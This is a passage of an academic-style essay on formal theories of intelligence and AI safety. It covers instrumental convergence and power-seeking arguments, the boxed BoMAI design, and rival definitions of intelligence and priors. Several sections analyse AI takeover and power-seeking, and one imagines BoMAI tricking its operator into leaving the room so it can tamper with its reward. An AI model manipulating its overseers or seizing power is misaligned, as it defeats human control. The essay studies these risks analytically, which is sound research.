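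He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from rearrangements. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, but his upbringing made none of them likely. Similarly, training might reliably produce a system that would rather be switched off than harm people, however many rearrangements of its values would give it the opposite preference.

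This is a good reason not to read the theorem's "most" as a probability. Whether training is so reliable is an empirical question, and Thorstad offers little evidence that it is. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model knows what people consider wrong, but much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act. Thorstad grants that some misaligned goals may arise and escape detection, and he concludes only that the leading arguments fail.

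### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have random desires. He imagines an agent, Sia, for whom each possible world has a random desirability. These values are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any single choice between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, regardless of the resources or safety each offers.

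One could reply that looking at single choices misses the point of instrumental convergence, which is to get into a better position for later choices. When Gallow considers sequences of choices, he finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. At the fork, Sia has one plan that starts by going left and three that start by going right. If all four are equally likely to be best, she goes right with probability 3/4. Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense, because he describes worlds finely enough to include what Sia chooses, so even a prisoner with three useless buttons has three plans.

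He finds a second bias, towards options that leave less to chance. If the desires follow a normal distribution and an option leads to world $W$ with probability $P(W)$, the spread of the option's possible expected utilities is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$. The square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds. A gamble's expected utility averages several random values, so it tends to be closer to the middle, and the gamble is less likely to be the best of several options.

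These biases can conflict, because a plan to gain power may open up many choices but have unpredictable results. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would win in a given case. Suppose going left offers two certain outcomes, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and going right offers three plans, each spread over so many outcomes that its expected reward is about 1/2 however the rewards are drawn. Going right is then best only if both rewards on the left are below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. If the plans on the right also had certain outcomes, going right would be best 3/5 of the time.

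Gallow concedes that instrumental convergence contains grains of truth, including a bias towards preserving one's own desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

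### How much can a defender prove?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He drops rewards and discounting and considers agents that move through a finite tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. Each position in the tree offers the agent a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. He draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and gives probability zero to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. He compares positions in four ways.

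| One position gives more power than another if | Chance that a random agent prefers it |
|---|---|
| it offers all the other's lotteries and some more | above 1/2 |
| its lotteries extend beyond the other's in every direction | 1 |
| it meets the first condition after a relabelling of outcomes | at least 1/2 |
| it meets the second condition after a relabelling of outcomes | above 1/2 |

Survival meets the first condition, with a little idealisation, because a dead agent has only one lottery and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. More money or computing power might meet the second condition, if it helps with every goal. The fork meets only the third condition, because going right gives up L.

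Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet the first two conditions, since most choices close off something. He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "shield" lets the agent exclude one of them and leaves the others equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the shield and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from the shield and 1/2 from the boost. A distribution over agents can consist entirely of either kind without favouring any particular outcome, so two such distributions can produce opposite preferences.

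The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser prefers anything else to it, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an agent with a good chance of taking over than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it may want.

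Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. For example, if four friends order a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, all four have absolute power over the toppings. His defence is therefore compatible with much of what Gallow and Thorstad say. Tarsney differs from them mainly in emphasis, and he says that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

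### A universal agent without outside ambitions

AIXI always maximises its reward signal, so its goal is not random. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* remarks that this makes it very hard to deceive oneself into thinking AIXI is friendly. Whether AIXI seeks power depends on whether it expects power to increase its reward within its effective horizon. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI expect hell if it seeks power, or if it fails to. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* argues that the danger from power-seeking also depends partly on the structure of the agent's environment.

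*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that uses all three settings, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI's output can therefore affect the outside world only after the last reward it maximises has arrived, so outside power is of no use to it. In the fork example, this means that the hub lies beyond the end of the agent's lifetime.

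BoMAI also has to believe this, but its experience fits both a distal and a proximal model of its reward, as in the camera example. In the proximal model, the reward is the number stored in a particular memory cell. BoMAI might then gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes that number.

The prior is meant to rule out such models. Each candidate model may use only $\ell$ cells of memory to calculate what happens during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events influence the current rewards should need more cells than one in which the outside world stands still until the episode is over, because it has to keep track of those events during the episode. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, unlike AIXI, which averages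 over all of them.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. They need several assumptions.

- The true environment has a positive weight in the prior.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that makes current rewards depend on BoMAI's influence outside needs more memory than the true environment.
- The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

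The memory assumption is the least certain. To support it, the paper reports that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the theorem requires it to hold for every accurate model of the dangerous kind.

The theorem also doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be, and a very small value can make false models harder to reject. With $\beta = 1/2$, a false model that uses ten cells fewer than the true one starts with an advantage of about 1,000 to 1. With $\beta = 1/1000$, the advantage is $10^{30}$ to 1, and BoMAI needs about 100 bits of evidence to overcome it. Until BoMAI has enough evidence to reject the false models, it isn't guaranteed to plan with a harmless one.

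BoMAI still learns to be useful. Like Mentee, it learns from a human mentor and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the mentor's policy also has a positive weight and the priors have finite entropy. But it earns that reward by convincing the operator, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover the mistake and try again. The short horizon makes the failure hard to avoid, however, because the operator has to reward a proposed cancer treatment, for example, before anybody outside the room can test it.

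## Do other formal definitions avoid free parameters?

Several researchers have defined intelligence without Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over environments, some to avoid the reference machine. Their definitions remove some of the choices that the sum requires, but always replace them with something else.

### Choosing the tasks openly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Over a chosen scope of tasks, a system's score is

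$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every curriculum $C$, or course of training, after which the system solves the task, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. $G$ measures how far a solution has to go beyond the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. $P$ measures the relevant information the system started with, and $E$ measures the relevant information it picked up.

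In this formula, the scope and the task values replace the average over all computable environments and the preference for simple ones, and they can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose two systems always solve both tasks in the scope, and $\theta_T$ is 1. System A has a fraction of 1.2 on the first task and 0.4 on the second, while system B has 0.6 and 0.8. If the tasks are equally valuable, A scores 0.8 and B 0.7. If the second task is worth twice as much as the first, A scores 1.0 and B 1.1.

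Chollet calls the task values the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition and recommends choosing tasks that matter to people. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way as human bodies. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. To compare people and machines fairly, he would use only tasks that rely on what people seem to know from birth about objects, agents, small numbers and space.

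Chollet's definition still depends on a reference machine. $G$, $P$ and $E$ are all ratios of program lengths, so he assumes, in passing, a fixed universal machine. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task has 1,000 bits, and the system already contains 400 of them, so that $P$ is 0.4. On a machine whose built-in instructions supply 500 of the other bits, the shortest program has only 500 bits, of which the system still contains 400, and $P$ rises to 0.8. The score also depends on the curricula, since a better teacher raises it. Chollet chose to measure efficiency in information, and he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. He doesn't present his definition as the only valid one, and a reply in dialogue form, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills.

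Nine years earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made the choice of tasks explicit. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior distributions over both. The definition can do without a reference machine because these distributions don't have to be derived from program lengths, but someone still has to choose them. If they put nearly all the weight on winning at chess, Deep Blue scores very high, so Goertzel adds a separate measure of how general a system is. A second version of the definition adjusts the score for the computing resources the agent uses. If the score is simply divided by resources used, an agent that achieves half as much with a quarter of the computing scores twice as high, but this is only one of many possible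 ways to weigh achievement against computing.

Goertzel's earlier series of papers, *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), relied on "an assumed measure of the simplicity of goals and environments", which is closer to Legg and Hutter's approach. A post in the forum thread *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests getting the distribution by updating the universal prior on data from our universe. That would reduce the influence of the reference machine, but somebody would have to choose the data.

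### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use neither a reference machine nor rewards. They derive ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and speed, from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each domain has a weight of 10%. In October 2025 they scored GPT-5 at 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for long-term storage of new memories.

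Psychologists developed the theory for other purposes, so they can't be accused of tailoring it to a particular AI system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this kind of protection, because a system can't pass by excelling in a few convenient domains. But it distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result.

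Even the list of ten domains required decisions. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard table of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. The table treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains. If we average these two domains into one and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61%, because it was weak in both.

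Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage gets nine points, but it is doubtful that a system that retains nothing new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average of the domain scores. The choice of average can matter far more than the choice of domains. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total to zero.

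### An election among environments

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives up numerical scores and asks only which of two agents is more intelligent. He treats the environments as voters. Each one votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Some rule then has to determine which sets of environments are big enough to win, and an ultrafilter is a rule of this kind. It is a list of winning blocs that meets four conditions:

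- The empty bloc doesn't win.
- A winning bloc still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common are also a winning bloc.
- If a bloc doesn't win, all the other voters together do.

With finitely many voters, these conditions produce a dictatorship, in which one environment decides every election. An infinite set of voters also allows "free" ultrafilters, which have no dictator. Under a free ultrafilter, an agent's results in any finite number of environments don't affect its rank. Hibbard had complained of the opposite problem, that a finite number of environments determines almost all of a Legg–Hutter score.

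Alexander's comparison needs no reference machine, and it ignores the size of a victory, so winning by 10,000 counts no more than winning by 0.00001. But the ultrafilter replaces the machine as a free parameter. Suppose one agent earns more in every even-numbered environment and another earns more in every odd-numbered one. Some free ultrafilters make the even-numbered environments a winning bloc and others make the odd-numbered ones a winning bloc, so the choice of ultrafilter decides which agent ranks higher. Alexander calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter", which can also absorb decisions about discounting and risk. Logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete free ultrafilter, so one can't check which agent a given one favors in such a case.

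In return, he gets theorems that hold for every ultrafilter. For example, suppose A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′. Then a team that acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd is more intelligent than the corresponding team of A′ and B′. The proof makes this result look less impressive, because one of the two groups of environments, those with an even first observation or those with an odd one, decides every comparison by itself. The team therefore ranks exactly level with one of its members, and the other has no effect on its ranking.

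### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI's computer stands outside the world that AIXI acts on, and it has unlimited time. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, let the environment run the agent instead. Programmers write an initial program $\pi_1$ into some part of the world's memory, and the world computes everything that happens afterwards, including what becomes of the program. The best initial program is

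$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\ell}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

In this equation, $\pi_t$ is what that part of the memory contains at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible content given the earlier ones. The function $u$ assigns a utility to each sequence of contents, $\gamma_t$ is the discount function, and $\ell$ is the maximum length of the initial program.

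The agent no longer has a machine of its own, a time limit for its calculations or separate sets of actions and percepts. The utility function and the discount function remain, and a limit on the program's length is new. Without this limit the best program might be infinitely long, so Orseau and Ring set it at the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The reference machine also remains, because they suggest using a universal mixture for $\rho$, biased by what we know about the real world, and a universal mixture depends on a machine.

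One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Patterns that drift in from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square has to develop ways of avoiding them. The agent may soon move away from its original square or blend into its surroundings, so the utility function must specify which cells it depends on. They mention the heart and the whole grid as possibilities.

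Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even deciding whether something is an agent requires choices of this kind. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts to what it observes. Judging whether a system meets these conditions requires four prior commitments, which together make up a "reference frame".

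In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of 20°, and any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero. A thermostat that turns on the heating when the room gets cold could count as adaptive because it responds to its input, or as non-adaptive because it always follows the same rule.

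Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples support the claim that judgements about agency need a criterion. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of criterion arbitrary, which the examples support less well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent when this helps us to predict it, and by that test a working thermostat is a better candidate than a rock. The argument matters for Legg–Hutter intelligence because the formula can't be applied until someone has decided where the agent ends and the environment begins.

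### Bennett's objective upper bound

Michael Timothy Bennett makes the strongest claim to have avoided subjective choices. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he attributes the reference machine problem to separating software from the hardware that interprets it, which he compares to Descartes's division between mind and body. If $f_1$ is a program, $f_2$ its interpreter and $f_3$ the world, then success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a claim about $f_1$ alone is subjective. Bennett instead describes the agent as part of the world from the start.

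In his theory the world has states, and a fact is a set of states, namely those in which it holds. A body can register only some facts, which make up its vocabulary $\mathfrak{v}$. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold together, and a policy is a statement too. The weakness of a statement $l$ is the number of statements that contain it:

$$w(l) = |\{y \in L_{\mathfrak{v}} : l \subseteq y\}|,$$

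where $L_{\mathfrak{v}}$ is the set of all statements in the vocabulary. A weak policy rules out little. Among the policies that fit the examples seen so far, Bennett would have a learner choose the weakest, where Occam's razor recommends the shortest. He reports that this rule improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500% in experiments. Intelligence reaches its objective upper bound when a learner follows this rule with a vocabulary that contains every fact. He concedes that no system we can build will attain it, because all our systems have finite vocabularies.

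For finite vocabularies, a small example shows that the choice of vocabulary matters. Suppose a learner has seen two coins tossed together twice. Two heads won and two tails lost, so the policies "the first coin shows heads" and "the second coin shows heads" both fit. Let the vocabulary consist of these two policies plus the facts "two tails" and "first heads, second tails". The first policy appears in three statements, because it can stand alone, with the second policy, or with "first heads, second tails". The second policy appears in only two, because it is incompatible with "first heads, second tails". The learner prefers the policy that appears in more statements, so it bets on the first coin. If we replace "first heads, second tails" with "first tails, second heads", the learner bets on the second coin, although the coins and the evidence are the same. A special-purpose reference machine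 can change which of two hypotheses is preferred in much the same way.

Bennett could fairly reply that nobody picks a vocabulary as one picks a reference machine, because a body's physical make-up determines which distinctions it can draw. A builder can at least find out what a sensor registers. But the same body has many vocabularies. For example, we can describe a computer by its voltages, its machine instructions or the functions of a programming library. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), which renames weakness "freedom", explains a vocabulary as the distinctions that a body can implement "at the chosen layer".

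In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) even uses this freedom. He shows that one can choose a finite vocabulary in which the weaker of two statements is also the shorter, and argues that engineers and natural selection tend to favour such vocabularies. This may well explain why Occam's razor works in practice. It also resembles Solomonoff's later view that a good reference machine contains what its users already know.

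The upper bound is supposed to avoid the problem, since a vocabulary with every fact leaves nothing to choose. Bennett argues that complexity then becomes meaningless, because a single fact can replace any longer statement that holds in the same states. But his definition of weakness doesn't treat the two as equivalent, so weakness depends on how we write a policy, when it was meant to depend only on what the policy does. For example, two coins have four states, which gives sixteen possible facts. The pair of facts "first coin heads" and "second coin heads" holds in exactly the same state as the single fact "two heads", but 64 statements contain the pair and 128 contain the single fact.

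One could repair the definition by counting the states in which a policy holds, but the result would depend on how finely we divide the world. If we split "heads, then tails" into two states according to where the second coin lands, "the first coin shows heads" holds in three states and "the second coin shows heads" still holds in two. For continuous worlds, Bennett replaces the count with a measure, which someone has to supply.

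Bennett's theory also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a choice of weights. The reason given is that any other distribution would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. Chollet remarks that the tasks that matter in our universe, given its laws of physics, are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Hibbard found that all agents score the same when all environments in his class count equally, and Bennett's definitions seem to lead to a similar result. A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them, and a policy is correct if it permits exactly those outputs. For any given inputs, each policy is therefore correct for exactly one set of outputs, so every policy, weak or strong, is correct for the same number of tasks.

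The 2026 paper favors weak policies in a different way. It assumes that a policy does well if it permits the outputs that unseen situations require. A policy that permits three outputs in some situation can meet seven possible requirements, one for every non-empty set of those outputs, while a policy that permits one output can meet only one. Under this assumption, permitting more never hurts, but it would hurt in a world where one wrong action leads to hell. Bennett's experiments are good evidence that weakness is a useful rule for the tasks he tried, but they can't establish that the rule is objective, because they needed a vocabulary and a set of tasks. He says his results mean something only if one accepts that his formalism reflects reality.

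### Open and silent choices

Alexander concludes from his use of ultrafilters that when a definition can't avoid arbitrary choices, it should present them as parameters rather than build them in. Goertzel does this with his distributions and Chollet with his task values. Two people who disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent can then check whether they disagree about the systems or about the tasks. They can't easily do this when a definition fixes a choice without presenting it as a parameter, as Chollet's does with the universal machine and Bennett's with the division of the world into states. Readers can then easily mistake a consequence of that choice for a discovery about intelligence.

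Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition. An open parameter leaves a range of definitions, but so does a formula that doesn't specify its reference machine.

Disclosing a free parameter is more useful when readers can try other settings. Alexander says openly that his definition depends on a free ultrafilter, but nobody can specify one, let alone compare two. Hendrycks and colleagues publish their domain scores and weights, so a reader who thinks memory should count for less can recalculate GPT-5's score in a minute.

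## Do these choices carry values?

A critic of the equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence could object that the weights are arbitrary, that they change which system scores higher, or that they rest on a mistaken view of which abilities are worth having. People often confuse these objections, but one can be right while another is wrong.

A free parameter doesn't necessarily bring values into a theory just because the theory leaves it open and the choice makes a difference. Suppose a programmer starts a game-playing agent's random number generator with the number 7. The choice is arbitrary, and it changes the agent's moves and perhaps the result, but the programmer doesn't think the games that follow from 7 are better than other games. By contrast, a hospital that designs a reward for a scheduling agent and counts a saved life for more than a saved hour has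 judged what is worth having, and that judgement isn't arbitrary.

The prior is the hardest case because it looks like a claim about the world but can affect an agent's choices just as a claim about what matters would.

### Weight times stakes

Suppose an agent gives environment X a weight of 0.8 and environment Y a weight of 0.2. The most it can gain is 0.25 in X and 1 in Y. If a policy achieves a share $x$ of what is available in X and a share $y$ of what is available in Y, its expected value is

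$$0.8 \times 0.25\,x + 0.2 \times 1\,y = 0.2\,(x + y).$$

Another agent gives both environments a weight of 0.5 and can gain up to 1 in either, so it values the same policy at $0.5\,(x+y)$. The two agents rank all policies in the same order. Their rankings still match after they make the same observations, because each observation multiplies an environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment, which is the same for both agents. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether an agent considers Y unlikely but important, or just as likely and important as X.

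The same trick works for any prior. Let $w(\mu)$ be the weights in a universal mixture and $q(\mu)$ any other positive weights. Then

$$\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \sum_{\mu} q(\mu)\left[\frac{w(\mu)}{q(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}\right].$$

The left side describes an agent that believes $w$ and cares equally about reward in every environment. It behaves the same way as the agent on the right side, which believes $q$ and cares more about some environments than others.

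Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of a payoff may depend on the state of the world in which it is received. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, a probability and a utility function can represent them. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why the choices identify the probability and utility only as a pair, although Savage seemed to have shown that the probability is unique. For example, choices that fit a probability of 1/2 for some event also fit 1/3 if every payoff is worth twice as much when the event occurs.

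Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth one crown if some event happens and half a crown if it doesn't. A person is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. In crowns, though, she is indifferent between winning one crown if the event happens and half a crown if it doesn't. If we assume instead that a crown is worth the same to her either way, her probability is 1/3, and nothing in her bets determines which assumption to make.

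Savage's probability is unique only by the convention that a payoff has the same value in every state. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities aren't unique in general and offer an economic reason for choosing one. The definition of AIXI uses a similar convention, that a reward of 1 counts equally in every environment. This convention lets us read the weights as probabilities, because otherwise only the product of each environment's weight and its stakes affects what the agent does.

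### Caring about possible worlds

The computer engineer Wei Dai went further and suggested that a prior may simply be a set of preferences. His post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
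- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each.

All four interpretations of the prior's weights have trouble with arbitrariness. The starting weights should express complete ignorance, yet anyone who inspected a universal prior could work out which universal machine it was based on. Wei Dai asks where that information came from. Evolution may have built useful assumptions into our genes, but if it did so by something like learning from evidence, the same question applies to evolution's own starting assumptions. He leans towards interpreting the weights as how much we care about each possible world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

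A commenter objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, and that one might as well give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out as one wishes. The reply was that caring about a world doesn't make it the only one, and most people also care about the less convenient worlds. If somebody proved to you that all possible worlds are real, and you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you presumably already care more about simple worlds than about lucky ones. The commenter thought this was a good point but answered that wishing had never worked for him, which suggested that he lived in one particular, simple world. But his memories fit equally well with a world where wishes start to work tomorrow, so they support his conclusion only if he already gives such worlds little weight.

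Reading the prior as pure preference seems to give up too much for an agent that predicts, but it is more natural for Legg–Hutter intelligence. The weights in $\Upsilon$ determine how much success in each environment adds to the score, like the weights in a school examination, and no one uses them to predict anything. Hibbard's complaint that the formula treats programs as questions, not as answers, also supports this reading.

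### Can forecasts tell the two apart?

Beliefs, unlike preferences, can be more or less accurate. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives the example of a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Few people would dismiss this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. But on some universal machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a short program. The usual reply is that predictions converge with unlimited evidence, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to open the door.

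The two agents that behave alike still make different forecasts. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, the agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 forecasts heads with probability 0.74, and the agent with equal weights forecasts 0.5. Telling them apart this way only requires access to their forecasts, which is easy in AIXI because the formula calculates the probabilities separately from the rewards. According to *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, pretrained neural networks also expose their predictions, at least until reinforcement learning trains them to act without exposing an explicit plan.

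Paying an agent for accurate forecasts is less reliable. A logarithmic score, which rewards the forecaster with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, normally makes honesty the best policy. But suppose the first agent cares four times as much about its score in Y as in X. It then does best to report a probability of 0.5 for each, because it maximises

$$0.8 \times 0.25 \ln p + 0.2 \times 1 \ln(1-p).$$

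The payment has brought back the product that the forecast was meant to take apart.

Matolcsi meets the same obstacle when he tries to define probabilities by bets. Someone may prefer a bet that pays one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays ten dollars if there is, yet still think hyperinflation quite likely, because ten dollars would then buy very little. He looks for a prize with a constant value and tries a piece of chocolate, then a happy planet that appears far away and is unaffected by anything on Earth. The planet works for bets on rain and inflation but not on the number of alien civilisations, because one more happy planet may add less value to a universe that already has many. So we can separate belief from preference well enough for everyday questions, but perhaps not for questions about what kind of universe this is.

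Another method relies on the agent's power to influence events. If the first agent expects to achieve the same share of the stakes in both X and Y, it would give something up to make Y more likely, since Y offers more, but the second agent wouldn't. Many decision theorists have held that choices reveal beliefs only where such influence exists, though Baccelli argues that under the same assumptions some models of choice reveal them without it. AIXI cannot influence which environment it is in, because its actions change what happens under the environment's rule but not the rule itself.

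Accuracy also gives little basis for judging the starting weights. Before the first observation there is nothing to score, and after many observations agents with different priors usually agree about what they will see next. If two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent actually observes, as the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture do under a dogmatic prior, checking forecasts can't distinguish them. Checking forecasts therefore works for the parts of a prior that experience would correct anyway.

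### Wrong belief or wrong goal?

These untested parts of the prior can make an agent with mistaken beliefs look like one with bad goals. In a 2026 discussion below *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, Wyeth described an AIXI whose prior gives too much weight to a false account of where rewards come from. Its literal goal is still to maximise reward, but its behaviour may look a lot like goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. He added that the distinction between goals and beliefs "can be a bit fragile".

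Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game are fair and a player always guesses 2. She may want money but believe that any other guess brings disaster, or she may just like saying "two". As long as she keeps guessing 2, nothing distinguishes these explanations. If someone makes her guess 1 for a while and she wins, she will change her guesses if she had feared disaster, but not if she just likes saying "two". The difference exists but can fairly be called fragile, because it shows only in a situation that the agent's own policy avoids.

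So far the observer could assume that the agent chose sensibly, given its beliefs and goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the whole policy $\pi$ has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because some planner outputs $\pi$ for every reward function.

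The player who always guesses 2 could therefore be a perfect planner who wants to lose money, since no guess earns less on average when the coins are fair. She could also want to win money but plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and guess 2 mechanically.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not pick out the sensible explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that produces $\pi$ must contain at least about as much information as $\pi$. Some absurd pairs contain hardly more, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs $\pi$, or a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases would be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives a pair of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

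They measure length on a reference machine and concede that the result fails on a machine with the right answer built in. They need the machine to be "reasonable", but say that nobody knows how to define "reasonable". So the choice of machine can even affect which goals an observer attributes to someone.

They conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, which no observation of behaviour can supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The argument means that one can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether a prior is a belief or a value. One has to know how the agent works, or why its designer chose the prior. Beliefs and goals may still be different things, just as the dollars and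 crowns in the bets are different currencies.

### Is a later reward worth less?

Discounting raises the question of value more directly. In 1928, the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination.

Derek Parfit developed the objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, it makes no moral difference whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. He compared distance in time to distance in space, since nobody thinks an injury matters less for every mile between the victim and the person responsible. Small discount rates also have enormous effects over long periods. At a rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion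 deaths 430 years from now.

Parfit rejected pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. He accepted that there are often other good reasons to give later effects less weight. The effects may be less certain, later people may be richer, and money set aside now can grow. But these reasons correlate only roughly with time, and he wanted people to account for each separately instead of hiding them all in one discount rate.

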